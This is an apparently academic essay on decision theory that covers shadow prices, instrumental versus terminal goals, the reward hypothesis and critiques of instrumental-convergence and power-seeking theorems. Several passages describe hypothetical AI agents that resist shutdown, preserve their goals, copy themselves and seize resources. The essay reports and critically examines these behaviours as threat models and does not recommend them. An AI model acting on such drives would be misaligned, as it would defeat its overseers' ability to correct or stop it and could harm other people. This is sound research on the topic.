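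Finding the right multipliers is a linear program too, which mathematicians call the *dual* of the original. The task is to choose a price p for steel and a price q for machine-hours that make the whole stock as cheap as possible, on the condition that the ingredients of a box never cost less than the box:

minimize 12p + 12q

subject to p + 2q ≥ 1, 2p + q ≥ 1, p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

The answer is p = q = 1/3, so the stock is worth 4 + 4 = 8, the number of boxes the factory can make. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program has a best solution, its dual has one too, and the two totals are equal. The prices therefore divide the whole output among the resources that produced it.

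Now suppose the factory has 30 units of steel but still only 12 machine-hours. It should use process B alone, which makes 12 boxes and leaves 6 units of steel over. More steel would be useless, so its price is 0, while another machine-hour would make another box, so its price is 1. With only 3 units of steel, the prices are the other way round:

| Steel | Machine-hours | Best output (boxes) | Price of steel | Price of a machine-hour |
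|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

Three factory owners want only paperclips, and each has 12 machine-hours but a different stock of steel. The worth of another unit of steel falls from 1 to 1/3 when the stock passes 6 units, and from 1/3 to 0 when it passes 24. The owner with less than 6 units should therefore look for steel, and the owner with more than 24 should look for machine time. For the owner in between, another unit of steel and another machine-hour are equally useful.

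A shadow price is reliable only for small changes. The last row has 18 more units of steel than the middle row. At 1/3 of a box per unit, that steel should add 6 boxes to the middle row's 8, but it adds only 4.

### Ships, factories and planners

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich published a booklet on planning production, after studying how a factory could get the most output from its resources. He showed that an optimal plan comes with a set of prices, which he called "resolving multipliers". Koopmans (1975) recalls in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* that the work remained unknown in the West until the late 1950s or early 1960s. By then the American mathematician George Dantzig and his colleagues had developed the same theory while working on scheduling for the US Air Force. Dantzig also invented the simplex method, a standard way to solve such problems.

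The economist Koopmans came to the subject during the Second World War, while looking for the best routes for empty merchant ships. He and Kantorovich shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Ragnar Bentzel stressed how similar their methods were, although Kantorovich worked in the Soviet Union and Koopmans in the United States. Shadow prices come from the resources, the technology and the objective, so they apply equally to a planned economy, a firm or a single agent.

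Koopmans lists four conditions that link the best plan to its prices:

- every process in use breaks even;
- no process makes a profit;
- any resource that is not fully used has a price of zero;
- no price is negative.

In the factory with 30 units of steel, process B breaks even because it uses one machine-hour, worth 1, to make a box worth 1. Process A would lose 1 because it would use two machine-hours to make the same box, so the factory should not run it.

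A foreman who knew only the prices could work this out without seeing the rest of the plan. Bentzel reports that both laureates saw this as a way to decentralize production decisions. Prices are not always enough, though. With 12 units of each resource, both processes break even at any scale, so the foreman could not work out from the prices alone that he should stop at 4 boxes.

Prices also resemble value functions when a plan extends over time. In his model of economic growth, Koopmans finds that selling a capital good now must bring the same return as renting it out briefly and then selling it. Like the Bellman equation, this condition sets a thing's worth today equal to what it yields now plus what it will be worth afterwards.

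### A market inside one agent

Readers commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), a forum post about the constraints that instrumental goals place on one another, discussed whether an agent with a single goal could run its affairs by such prices. One reader imagined being an AI with no rivals but too little computing power to plan every movement of every robot jointly. It would set up an internal "free market" with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else. Then it would go through its decisions one by one, look for changes that would "make money" at the current prices, adjust the prices, and repeat.

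Such a market would avoid many problems of real ones, because all its buyers and sellers would belong to the same agent. They would have no secrets from one another and no reason to argue over who gets the profits. If one activity harmed another, for example by polluting the air, the agent could create a pollution permit and price it. A paperclip maximizer organized this way could have thousands of departments, each trying to earn as much as possible in its own small business, and all would serve paperclip production.

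The same reader thought that ordinary firms would also gain from internal prices, and suggested charging 0.1% of a warehouse's upkeep for a couch occupying 4 of its 4,000 square metres. But that charge is based on average cost, which can be very different from a shadow price. In a half-empty warehouse, the space under the couch has no other use, so its shadow price is zero.

Another reader replied that duality theory supports the internal market, provided that agents always prefer more of a good to less and that nobody's demand for a good depends on who else has it. The second condition fails for some goods. If a rich person buys a designer handbag and a poorer person copies them, the rich person loses interest, and then the poorer person does too. The bag is then exclusive again, so the price may never settle. When two social networks become more useful as more people join, there are two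 possible equilibria, one for each network.

Even when an agent has only one goal, the worth of one means can depend on its other means. Suppose its robots can use either of two radio systems, and a radio is useful only if the other robots have the same kind. If nearly all of them have the worse system, replacing one radio at a time will look like a loss at every step, even if replacing them all would be a large gain. An agent that adjusts the value it assigns to each system one decision at a time could get stuck with the worse one.

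Another objection in the discussion was that if an AI's actions affected its reputation in a human society that reacted unpredictably, calculating how much reputation damage would set back its goal might be harder than avoiding the damage. The AI might do better to be cautious by default and consider exceptions individually.

### When no set of prices works

The readers' two conditions leave out the most important requirement, that the problem be *convex*. Roughly, an agent must always be able to mix two workable plans in any proportion, and doing more of something must never make it more productive. The paperclip factory meets this requirement because it can make fractions of a box. Many industries don't, because they produce more efficiently at large scale than at small, and Koopmans calls this the most conspicuous limitation of these models.

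Suppose the factory can make only whole boxes. With 12 units of steel and 12 machine-hours, it still makes 8. A thirteenth or fourteenth unit of steel now adds nothing, but a fifteenth lets it make 9 boxes, 3 by process A and 6 by process B. The three extra units are worth 0, 0 and 1 instead of 1/3 each. An owner who bought one extra unit at the old price would get nothing for it. An owner who bought steel one unit at a time, and only if the next unit was useful by itself, would never make a ninth box.

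With 13 units of steel, no prices meet all four of Koopmans's conditions. One best plan makes 4 boxes by each process and leaves a unit of steel unused, so steel must have a price of 0. Process A then breaks even only if a machine-hour is worth 1/2, and process B only if it is worth 1. The other best plan makes 3 boxes by process A and 5 by process B. It leaves a machine-hour unused, so machine-hours must have a price of 0, and the two processes then need different steel prices to break even.

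Real factories face this problem on a larger scale. In *The Allocation of Resources in the Presence of Indivisibilities*, Scarf (1994) argues that economies of scale arise largely because bridges, assembly lines and giant presses come only in certain sizes. Conversable Economist's *Remembering Herbert Scarf* (2015) quotes him as saying that prices in such cases "do not detect optimality." He advises economists to set derivatives aside and test a plan by comparing it with a limited set of similar plans, which he calls its neighbourhood. In the paperclip factory, this might mean checking whether making one fewer box by process A would free enough resources to make two more by process B.

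These failures affect the price of a single unit, but not the comparison used for the car key. The owner can still compare how many boxes the factory could make with three more units of steel (9) and without them (8). The Bellman equation doesn't need convexity either, because it compares whole states. If anything, indivisible means make the worth of a resource vary more with circumstances, since a unit of steel that is useless on its own is worth a whole box when the factory already has the other two units it needs.

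## Do instrumental goals follow the same rules as terminal values?

Someone can want cocoa powder for its own sake or because they are baking a cake, and how they go about getting it will depend on the reason. An agent with a simple and orderly terminal value can even have instrumental goals that break an axiom of expected utility theory.

### The cake and the cocoa

Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, or if the leftover milk ends up on the floor. But the cupboard has no cocoa, so they have to go out for some. If the oven melted or an egg broke during that trip, it would be a problem, because they still need the oven and the eggs for the cake. The goal of fetching cocoa therefore has unstated constraints against making the other steps harder.

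Suppose the cook can run or walk to the shop. Running is certain to get the cocoa before the shop closes, but has a 30% chance of knocking the only eggs off the counter on the way out. Walking doesn't endanger the eggs and has a 95% chance of getting there in time. Someone who wanted only cocoa would run, but the cook should walk, because walking gives a 95% chance of a cake and running gives 70%. The cook judges a trip by the value of the whole situation at the end, including the eggs, and not just by whether it ends with cocoa.

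The constraints apply only when the cake needs them. If the recipe has no eggs, the cook should run. The contrast between instrumental goals and terminal values is also clearest for an agent with only one terminal value. Someone who loved their kitchen for its own sake would have to be careful with it even while baking the cake, so a goal that comes with constraints is not necessarily instrumental.

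Wentworth and Lorell's other example is a chef whose only terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes a means to that success. Because the chef doesn't know what later customers will order, the chef has to avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools that might be needed for a wide range of dishes. There are also other chefs, so a chef who uses some eggs should put the rest back where the others will look for them, or tell the others where the eggs are.

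Clean plates, counter space and money are convergent instrumental goals within the restaurant because they help with almost every dish. A chef who cared only about one cake might grab as many plates as possible at the start, but a chef who cares about the restaurant leaves plates free for others and cleans a counter when well placed to do it.

One reader objected that the chefs are considerate because they share a terminal goal. The reader argued that two agents who know they want the same thing will coordinate and keep each other informed anyway, so the idea of an instrumental goal adds nothing. The reply was that the reader was thinking of subagents, while the proposal was about subgoals. In this view, the terminal goal is an optimization problem, and each instrumental goal is a smaller optimization problem with added constraints that keep its solution from interfering with the other subgoals.

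The reply seems right about waste and breakage, since even a cook who works alone has to protect the eggs. The objection is stronger against the constraints about being predictable and sharing information, which matter mostly because several people are looking for the same eggs. Even so, a forgetful cook working alone has a reason to put things back in their usual place. None of this makes the chef considerate towards everyone. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might be happy to make life harder for a taxi driver in another city.

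The discussion also covered how a planner could respect such constraints. An agent that builds paperclip factories could check how each action affects the final number of paperclips, but with many projects at once it would have to check combinations of actions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. It could instead restrict each project to local, reversible changes and skip these checks. The limits can also be flexible. A shadow price on eggs would discourage the cook from breaking them but allow it when the gain was large enough.

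### Ten units of food by dusk

Suppose an animal values only its own survival and needs 10 units of food by dusk. It has time to visit only one of two feeding sites. One always provides 8 units. The other provides 0 or 12 with equal probability, averaging 6.

| Food in reserve | Chance of survival with a sure 8 | Chance of survival with 0 or 12 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or 12 |
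| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | sure 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | no difference |

With nothing in reserve, the animal should gamble, even though the gamble yields less food on average, because 8 units wouldn't keep it alive. With 3 in reserve, the sure 8 brings it to 11, which is enough to survive, so it should refuse the gamble. The best choice switches at a reserve of exactly 2. An animal that valued food for its own sake, and valued each unit equally, would take the sure 8 whatever its reserve.

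Biologists call choices of this kind risk-sensitive foraging. The animal's utility function is always 1 for living and 0 for dying, so a doubled chance of survival is always twice as good. Only its attitude to risk in food changes, and that attitude is derived from how much food it already has. Someone who recorded only what the animal ate might mistake this for liking risk on some days and disliking it on others.

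The threshold also makes the value of food very uneven. One more unit saves an animal that would otherwise end the day with 9, but does nothing for an animal that would end with 5, because it would still die.

These preferences are odd, but for any given reserve they still fit a utility function for food. An amount x scores 1 if x plus the reserve is at least 10, and 0 otherwise, and the animal chooses between uncertain meals by comparing their average scores. Some instrumental goals can't be represented by average scores at all.

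### Packing for an unknown destination

One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions was independence, the rule that any part two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana and are offered a choice of two coins with the same weighting. On heads, one gives an apple and the other gives a banana. On tails, both give chocolate. Independence requires you to choose the coin with the apple, however the coins are weighted.

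A traveller who cares only about whether a trip succeeds can break this rule. The traveller may go north or south, and the bag has room for either warm clothes or light ones. The trip succeeds if the clothes suit the destination and fails if they don't. The traveller has to pack before learning the destination. If p is the probability of going north, the best the traveller can do is pack for the likelier destination, so the chance of success is

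V(p) = max(p, 1 − p)

Going north for certain is worth 1, and so is going south for certain. A fair coin toss between them is worth only 0.5.

The traveller is therefore indifferent between north and south. Now mix each of them half and half with south. North becomes a coin toss between north and south, while south remains south. By independence, the traveller should still be indifferent, but one option is now worth 0.5 and the other 1. No pair of utilities for "north" and "south" can fix this. Expected utility would require

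V(p) = p × u(north) + (1 − p) × u(south)

which is a straight line. Since both ends of the line are at 1, its middle would have to be at 1 as well.

The traveller is still an expected utility maximizer. The utility function gives 1 to "warm clothes in the north" and "light clothes in the south", and 0 to the other two combinations, and the traveller picks the bag with the highest expected utility. Independence holds for lotteries over these full outcomes but fails for lotteries over destinations. This is because a destination is only part of an outcome, and the traveller chooses the other part, the clothes, based on the probabilities of the destinations.

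The preference among destinations is an *induced preference*, economists' term for a preference among means or opportunities that derives from a preference among final outcomes. In section 1, people who broke independence when choosing between sums of money seemed to have no consistent utility function. The traveller's case suggests that such people may still have one, at least when they have something to decide before the uncertainty resolves.

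### Why it matters when the coin lands

If someone tosses the coin before the traveller packs, the trip always succeeds. The same fair coin is worth 1 before packing and 0.5 after it, so the traveller would give up anything worth less than half a successful trip to have it tossed early. More generally,

best average result with one bag for all destinations ≤ average result with the best bag for each destination

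and the two sides are equal only if some single bag is best wherever the traveller might go. An agent that can act on news never does worse by getting it sooner, provided that the news costs nothing and changes nothing else.

Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann–Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, and Machina (1984), in *Temporal Risk and the Nature of Induced Preferences*, studied preferences of this kind. Chew and Epstein (1989) cite both papers for the point that the timing of news generally matters. In 1978 Kreps and Porteus had published a model in which people could care about when uncertainty resolves even if learning earlier made no difference to any choice an observer could see. According to Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, the 1979 paper explained such preferences by an action the person takes in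 the meantime, and Machina did something similar for a slightly wider class of preferences.

In Ergin and Sarver's example, a woman may get a promotion and a large raise several years from now. If she learns today that she will get it, she can start spending more now by saving less or borrowing. If she has to wait to find out, spending more now could leave her in debt. So she has a reason to want the news early, even though the raise would start on the same date either way.

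Now suppose she has no savings and cannot borrow, but still wants to know. She may value early knowledge for its own sake, or, as Ergin and Sarver point out, she may have some other decision to make that the economist hasn't noticed, in which case her apparently intrinsic preference is instrumental. They prove that a wide class of preferences about timing can be represented as if the person took a hidden action before the uncertainty fully resolved. The theorem doesn't prove that anyone really takes such an action, and a person could have these preferences just because they hate waiting.

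Even thinking may be the hidden action. In another of their examples, two students each rank two schools, *a* and *b*. Student 1 has priority at *a*, and student 2 has priority at *b*. If student 2 ranks *b* first, student 1 will go to *a* however she ranks the schools. If student 2 ranks *a* first, student 1 will get whichever school she prefers. Seeing student 2's ranking can't get her a better place, but she may still want to see it before submitting her own, because she would then know whether comparing the schools is worth the effort.

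Independence can hold again if the description of a lottery includes when its uncertainty resolves. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) notes that the usual, history-independent form of Kreps and Porteus's preferences satisfies independence over lotteries described this way. The traveller's preferences also satisfy it for coins tossed before packing, because the value of such a toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes. Describing the options more fully removes the apparent inconsistency, and the traveller still has only one terminal value.

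### The reward hypothesis

If instrumental goals can break the axioms, perhaps some creatures have goals that no single number can express. The opposite view is common in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a *scalar reward*, a single number that the agent receives at each step. Researchers call this the *reward hypothesis*.

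To find what the hypothesis requires, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences among lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. They show that a suitable reward function exists if and only if these preferences meet five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that putting the same step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

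The first four axioms already give each whole history a utility, u. The fifth axiom allows the agent to build that utility up one step at a time:

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for step t, and h is the rest of the history. Arbital's paperclip maximizer fits this formula. Its reward each second is the number of paperclips that exist, γ is always 1, and the total is the number of paperclip-seconds.

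An agent with an equally simple terminal value can fail the fifth axiom. Suppose it cares only about the largest number of paperclips that ever exist at one time. Adding a second with 5 paperclips to two futures that peak at 3 and 4 makes the agent indifferent between them, but adding it to futures that peak at 6 and 7 doesn't change the agent's preference, so no fixed γ fits both cases. If the agent keeps track of the highest count so far, its reward can be the amount by which it beats that record. Bowling and colleagues note that a reward of this kind, equal to the latest change in utility, always exists under the first four axioms, but computing it may require remembering the entire history.

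### Can one reward express a limit?

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) accepts this theorem but warns that writing down a reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that the goals of living things break at least two of them.

In Hamidi and Deacon's account, an organism's terminal goal is to persist long enough to replicate. Its instrumental goals include finding food and keeping its temperature, salt and acidity within bounds. Hamidi and Deacon object to treating these drives as quantities to maximize. Because too much heat or acid is lethal, they see each drive as a limit to respect. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". They don't object to the number of drives.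 They concede that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that if a drive's importance depends on circumstances, those circumstances can be included in the description of the state.

For example, an animal might be able to spend the day in any of three places. It eats while it is out, and a hawk may kill it on the way home.

| Place | Food | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
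| Meadow | 10 | 20% |
| Hedge | 4 | 5% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% |

Suppose the animal's goal is to eat as much as possible on average while keeping its chance of death to 10% or less. The meadow's risk is over the limit, so the animal prefers the hedge. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether it goes to the burrow or to the other place. Mixing the hedge with the burrow gives an average of 2 units of food and a 2.5% risk. Mixing the meadow with the burrow gives 5 units and a 10% risk, which is just within the limit. The animal now prefers the meadow mixture, so its preferences violate independence.

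Continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst of three options to be exactly as good as the middle one, can also fail. If an orchard offered 7 units at a risk of exactly 10%, the animal would rank it above the hedge, and the hedge above the meadow. But a mixture of orchard and meadow with any chance of the meadow would exceed the risk limit and be worse than the hedge, so no mixture is exactly as good as the hedge. Bowling and colleagues had already used an abstract example to show that limits on an expected total can violate both axioms.

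Without the orchard, the animal's best policy is to choose at random, going to the meadow on average one day in three and to the hedge otherwise. This gives 6 units at a 10% risk, while no single place within the limit gives more than 4. An agent that maximizes an expected scalar reward never needs to randomize, because a mixture's expected reward is the average of its parts, so at least one part does as well as the mixture. Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that no scalar reward, maximized in expectation, can represent this goal.

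### An animal that wants only to survive

An animal whose one terminal value is survival doesn't have that goal, however. Suppose again that it needs 10 units of food by dusk. Its chance of survival depends on both the hawk and its reserve:

| Reserve | Meadow | Hedge | Burrow | Meadow one day in three, hedge otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
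| 10 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |

With an empty reserve, the animal should go to the meadow and accept a 20% risk from the hawk, because it will starve anywhere else. With 6 units it should accept a 5% risk, and with 10 it should stay in the burrow and accept none. The 10% limit is at best a rule of thumb for survival, and it does worse than these choices in every row. Under the limit, a starving animal can't go to the only place with enough food, and a well-fed one leaves the burrow and needlessly risks being eaten.

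The utility function behind the first three columns of probabilities is a simple scalar reward of 1 for living and 0 for dying. It can represent lethal limits because the five axioms allow utility to drop sharply when an animal has too little food or becomes too hot. The problem in the hawk example came from placing the limit on an average across possible outcomes instead of on what happens within each one. Hamidi and Deacon mention this when they explain why independence fails, but they argue as though physiological limits implied limits on expected risk.

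Goals of staying within a range are no harder in principle. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The Syntax and Semantics of Goals*, cite recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that take a running total into account and can therefore pursue goals such as keeping that total within a given range. An animal that senses its own temperature already has this kind of information.

Some people do want to limit expected risk. Bowling and colleagues describe a designer who wants an autonomous taxi to balance safety, speed and energy use. A taxi company could tell its cars to be as fast as possible while keeping the expected accident rate below a fixed limit, and this goal would break the axioms. But it refers to two quantities, speed and accidents, so it isn't a single terminal value like the paperclip maximizer's. Hamidi and Deacon also cite a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express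 more goals than scalar rewards can. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra goals break at least one axiom, and an agent that cares only about paperclips doesn't need them.

### Grass and grasshoppers

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that an organism's terminal goal violates completeness. Evolution produces many kinds of organism in different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. They conclude that persistence is a standard an organism either meets or doesn't, and that it does not provide a complete ranking.

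This seems to confuse two kinds of comparison. Completeness concerns how one agent ranks its own possible futures, so a grasshopper doesn't need a preference between being a grasshopper and being grass. A pass-or-fail standard is also a ranking, with two levels, and an agent can use it to rank lotteries by their chance of a pass, as the foraging animal does. Hamidi and Deacon may mean that evolution ranks nothing, which is true, but they also say that evolution has no purposes and so cannot be the agent.

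Completeness is a more serious problem for agents with many terminal values. Abel and colleagues take up an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Someone who cares about both happiness and justice may have no common respect in which to compare them. When no uncertainty is involved, an agent with a single terminal value can compare any two futures by how much of what it values each contains.

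How an agent ranks guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine how it treats risk, though. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips but dislikes variation, and scores a policy by the average number of paperclips minus three times the variance. A machine first makes either 0 or 1 paperclip, with equal probability, and then the agent may make one more. If the agent always makes one, it ends with 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it makes one only when the machine has made none, it always ends with exactly 1 and scores 1. The agent therefore chooses not to make a second paperclip when it already has one.

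Bowling and colleagues use an example of this form and trace the problem to the fifth axiom. They can repair it here by letting the reward depend on what the machine did. Abel and colleagues add that the independence axiom excludes risk-sensitive goals more generally. An agent with one terminal value can therefore fall outside the reward hypothesis because of its attitude to risk, and giving it a second terminal value wouldn't help.

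## Would an agent with one simple end settle into a few repetitive pursuits?

In the examples so far, an agent with one terminal value uses many means and changes them with its situation. Two arguments suggest that this variety would be shallow or short-lived. One is that agents with very different ends all need the same few things, such as energy and safety, so a paperclip maximizer would pursue little else. The other is that an efficient agent searches for a good method only while more searching is worth the effort, and then repeats the best one it has found.

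### The same means for almost every end

Omohundro (2008) imagined a robot that exists only to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources whatever the risk to anyone else. The robot can't win games while it is off, and it could win more with more computing power, so these behaviors would help it even though they aren't part of the rules of chess. In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls such subgoals "drives" because they appear in a wide variety of systems and operate unless something explicitly contradicts them. There are a number of these drives, which fall into "a few important categories".

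In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, but that certain means are useful across a wide range of goals and situations. He names five of these *convergent instrumental goals*: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

If he is right, an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants digits of pi would both begin by protecting themselves, gathering matter and energy, and building better machines. They might do this for a very long time before making paperclips or computing digits, and until then an observer could hardly tell their ends apart. This could suggest, perhaps wrongly, that a single end leads to about five pursuits.

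### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known mathematical support for convergence is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). In its models, as in the five-square chocolate game, an agent moves between states and follows the best policy for its rewards. But the paper leaves the rewards unspecified and examines what the best policies for most reward functions have in common.

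In their example, the agent has three ways to leave its starting point. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with one spot where it can stay and one it can only pass through. The third leads to a room on the right with two spots where it can stay. Once the agent enters either room, it can't leave.

Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. It will end up in one of four places, including shutdown, after possibly passing through a spot where it can't stay. The four places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and in the other 18 the agent should avoid being shut down.

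The theorem uses "most" in a similar way. A reward function's *permutations* are all the functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations make the first action strictly better as make it strictly worse.

The proof depends on swapping rewards. The right room contains a copy of the left room, so the agent can do anything on the right that it could do on the left, with the states relabelled. If going left is better under some reward function, then swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right better. Every permutation of the rewards that favors the left is therefore paired with one that favors the right, so the left can never have a majority.

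Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the value of the state under a given reward function, and γ is the number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front rescales the result to the scale of a single reward. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A spot in the right room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

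The original theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the permutations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that minimum to three quarters for the same example. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately is best for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

These results cover agents that act optimally in a world with finitely many states, and they require one set of options to contain a copy of another. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem also gives little support to the idea that a single end leads to a handful of pursuits, because it shows that many reward functions favor keeping options open, which preserves an agent's ability to do many different things.

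### Giving an agent random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's list by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it satisfies her. Gallow assumes that these numbers are independent of one another, that they all have the same expected value, and that each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it. The outcomes include Sia's own choices, so she might dislike interrupting a calculation of pi to collect resources.

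If Sia chooses once between two options, each is equally likely to suit her better, whatever the options are. Gallow finds three biases when she has more options or makes a series of choices.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if the random numbers follow a normal distribution. She values an act with a certain outcome at one random number, and an act with two equally likely outcomes at the average of two. Averages vary less than single numbers, so the certain act more often has the very high value needed to beat every alternative.

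She also tends to *keep her desires*. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. She should change them only if she prefers "change and get *a*" to both "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". If the values she assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, the chance of that is 1/3, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

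Finally, Sia favors *having more choices later*. In one of Gallow's games she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she can foresee her later choices, she takes the first only if it is her favorite, so she waits with probability 9/10.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, technology or resources. The bias towards more choices can even conflict with survival. For example, it favors Russian roulette over a safe option if the safe option ends the game and survivors of the roulette get another choice.

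### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Gallow also argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would delay the delivery.

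*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes the same distinction, but for a different reason. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which needs much more support than the fact that power is useful.

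Thorstad's reason doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, which has no concern for fairness to weigh against the money. Gallow's reason does apply, since time and steel spent on one means are unavailable for others. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it takes for a means to "promote" an end. If any increase in the chance of success is enough, many things promote paperclips without being worth the effort.

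Sia's random desires are also a poor model of a simple end. They assign unrelated numbers to almost identical worlds, so describing them would take an enormous list. A paperclip maximizer ranks worlds by one count, and more steel, energy and time will usually let it raise that count. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources is therefore weak evidence about a paperclip maximizer, which probably would seek them. Fetching milk is also a single simple end, but it is small and urgent, so it gives an agent little reason to accumulate anything.

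The power-seeking theorem has a similar limitation, because it describes many reward functions collectively and not any particular one. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but we can't infer from the swap what the actual person will do, or how easily they could have turned out that way. Thorstad (2024) adds in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that designers do not choose reward functions blindly.

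He also proposes replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If, as one could object, a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, then the number of states is a bad guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number. A paperclip maximizer would score every state in Dreamland by its paperclips, so if there are none, adding more states would not make Dreamland more attractive.

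### Why shared means are not few means

Even if Bostrom's five goals are useful for almost every end, it doesn't follow that an agent with one end has only five means. The five are means that most agents would share, and each agent could have many others. Similarly, almost every kitchen has a knife, a pan and some salt, but few kitchens contain only those three things.

Lists of convergent goals include only the means that agents with different ends share. A paperclip maximizer needs furnaces, wire and machines that bend it. An agent calculating pi needs fast multiplication and memory that doesn't corrupt its digits. A chess robot that wants to beat good players needs opening theory and a supply of such players. If each had a thousand means and shared five with the others, the remaining 995 would not appear on any list of convergent goals. Tarsney makes the comparison between agents explicit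 by defining convergence through a "random agent", one with a randomly generated utility function. A convergent goal is one that makes such an agent likely to choose one branch of a decision tree over another. This definition doesn't specify how many goals any single agent has.

The five goals are also broad categories. "Acquiring resources" covers mining iron, building solar panels, recycling scrap and negotiating with landowners. Most people want money, but a dentist and a fisherman do very different things to get it. An agent may move between activities within one category as their marginal values change.

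Convergence does make agents with different ends more alike, especially early on, so a hundred single-minded agents might differ little from one another. But each could still have a thousand instrumental goals, even if all hundred agents had the same ones.

### Explore first, then repeat

The argument from repetition is harder to answer, because it is compatible with the agent having many means. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky grants that a paperclip maximizer might use "quite complicated instrumental policies". He expects it to put some resources into looking for better ways to harvest matter and make paperclips, and the rest into using the best ways known so far. At first it would devote much of its effort to preparation. As further research yielded less, it would spend more of its time repeating the same method of making paperclips.

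A small example shows why. An agent can use a familiar machine that pays 0.5 paperclips a round, or a new one it has never tried. The new machine always pays 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise always pays 0. One trial reveals which kind it is. If *n* rounds remain, the agent's expected totals are

never trying it: 0.5n

trying it now: 0.3 × n + 0.7 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.65n − 0.35

In the second line, a good machine yields 1 in each of the *n* rounds, while with a bad one the agent loses a round before returning to the familiar machine.

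| Rounds left | Never try the new machine | Try it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 64.65 |

The trial is worthwhile if 0.15n is greater than 0.35, so at least three rounds must remain. The agent should try the machine at once, since waiting leaves fewer rounds in which to benefit. After that, it never needs to test the machine again. This is a simple case of the *exploration–exploitation tradeoff*, the choice between learning about new options and using the best known one.

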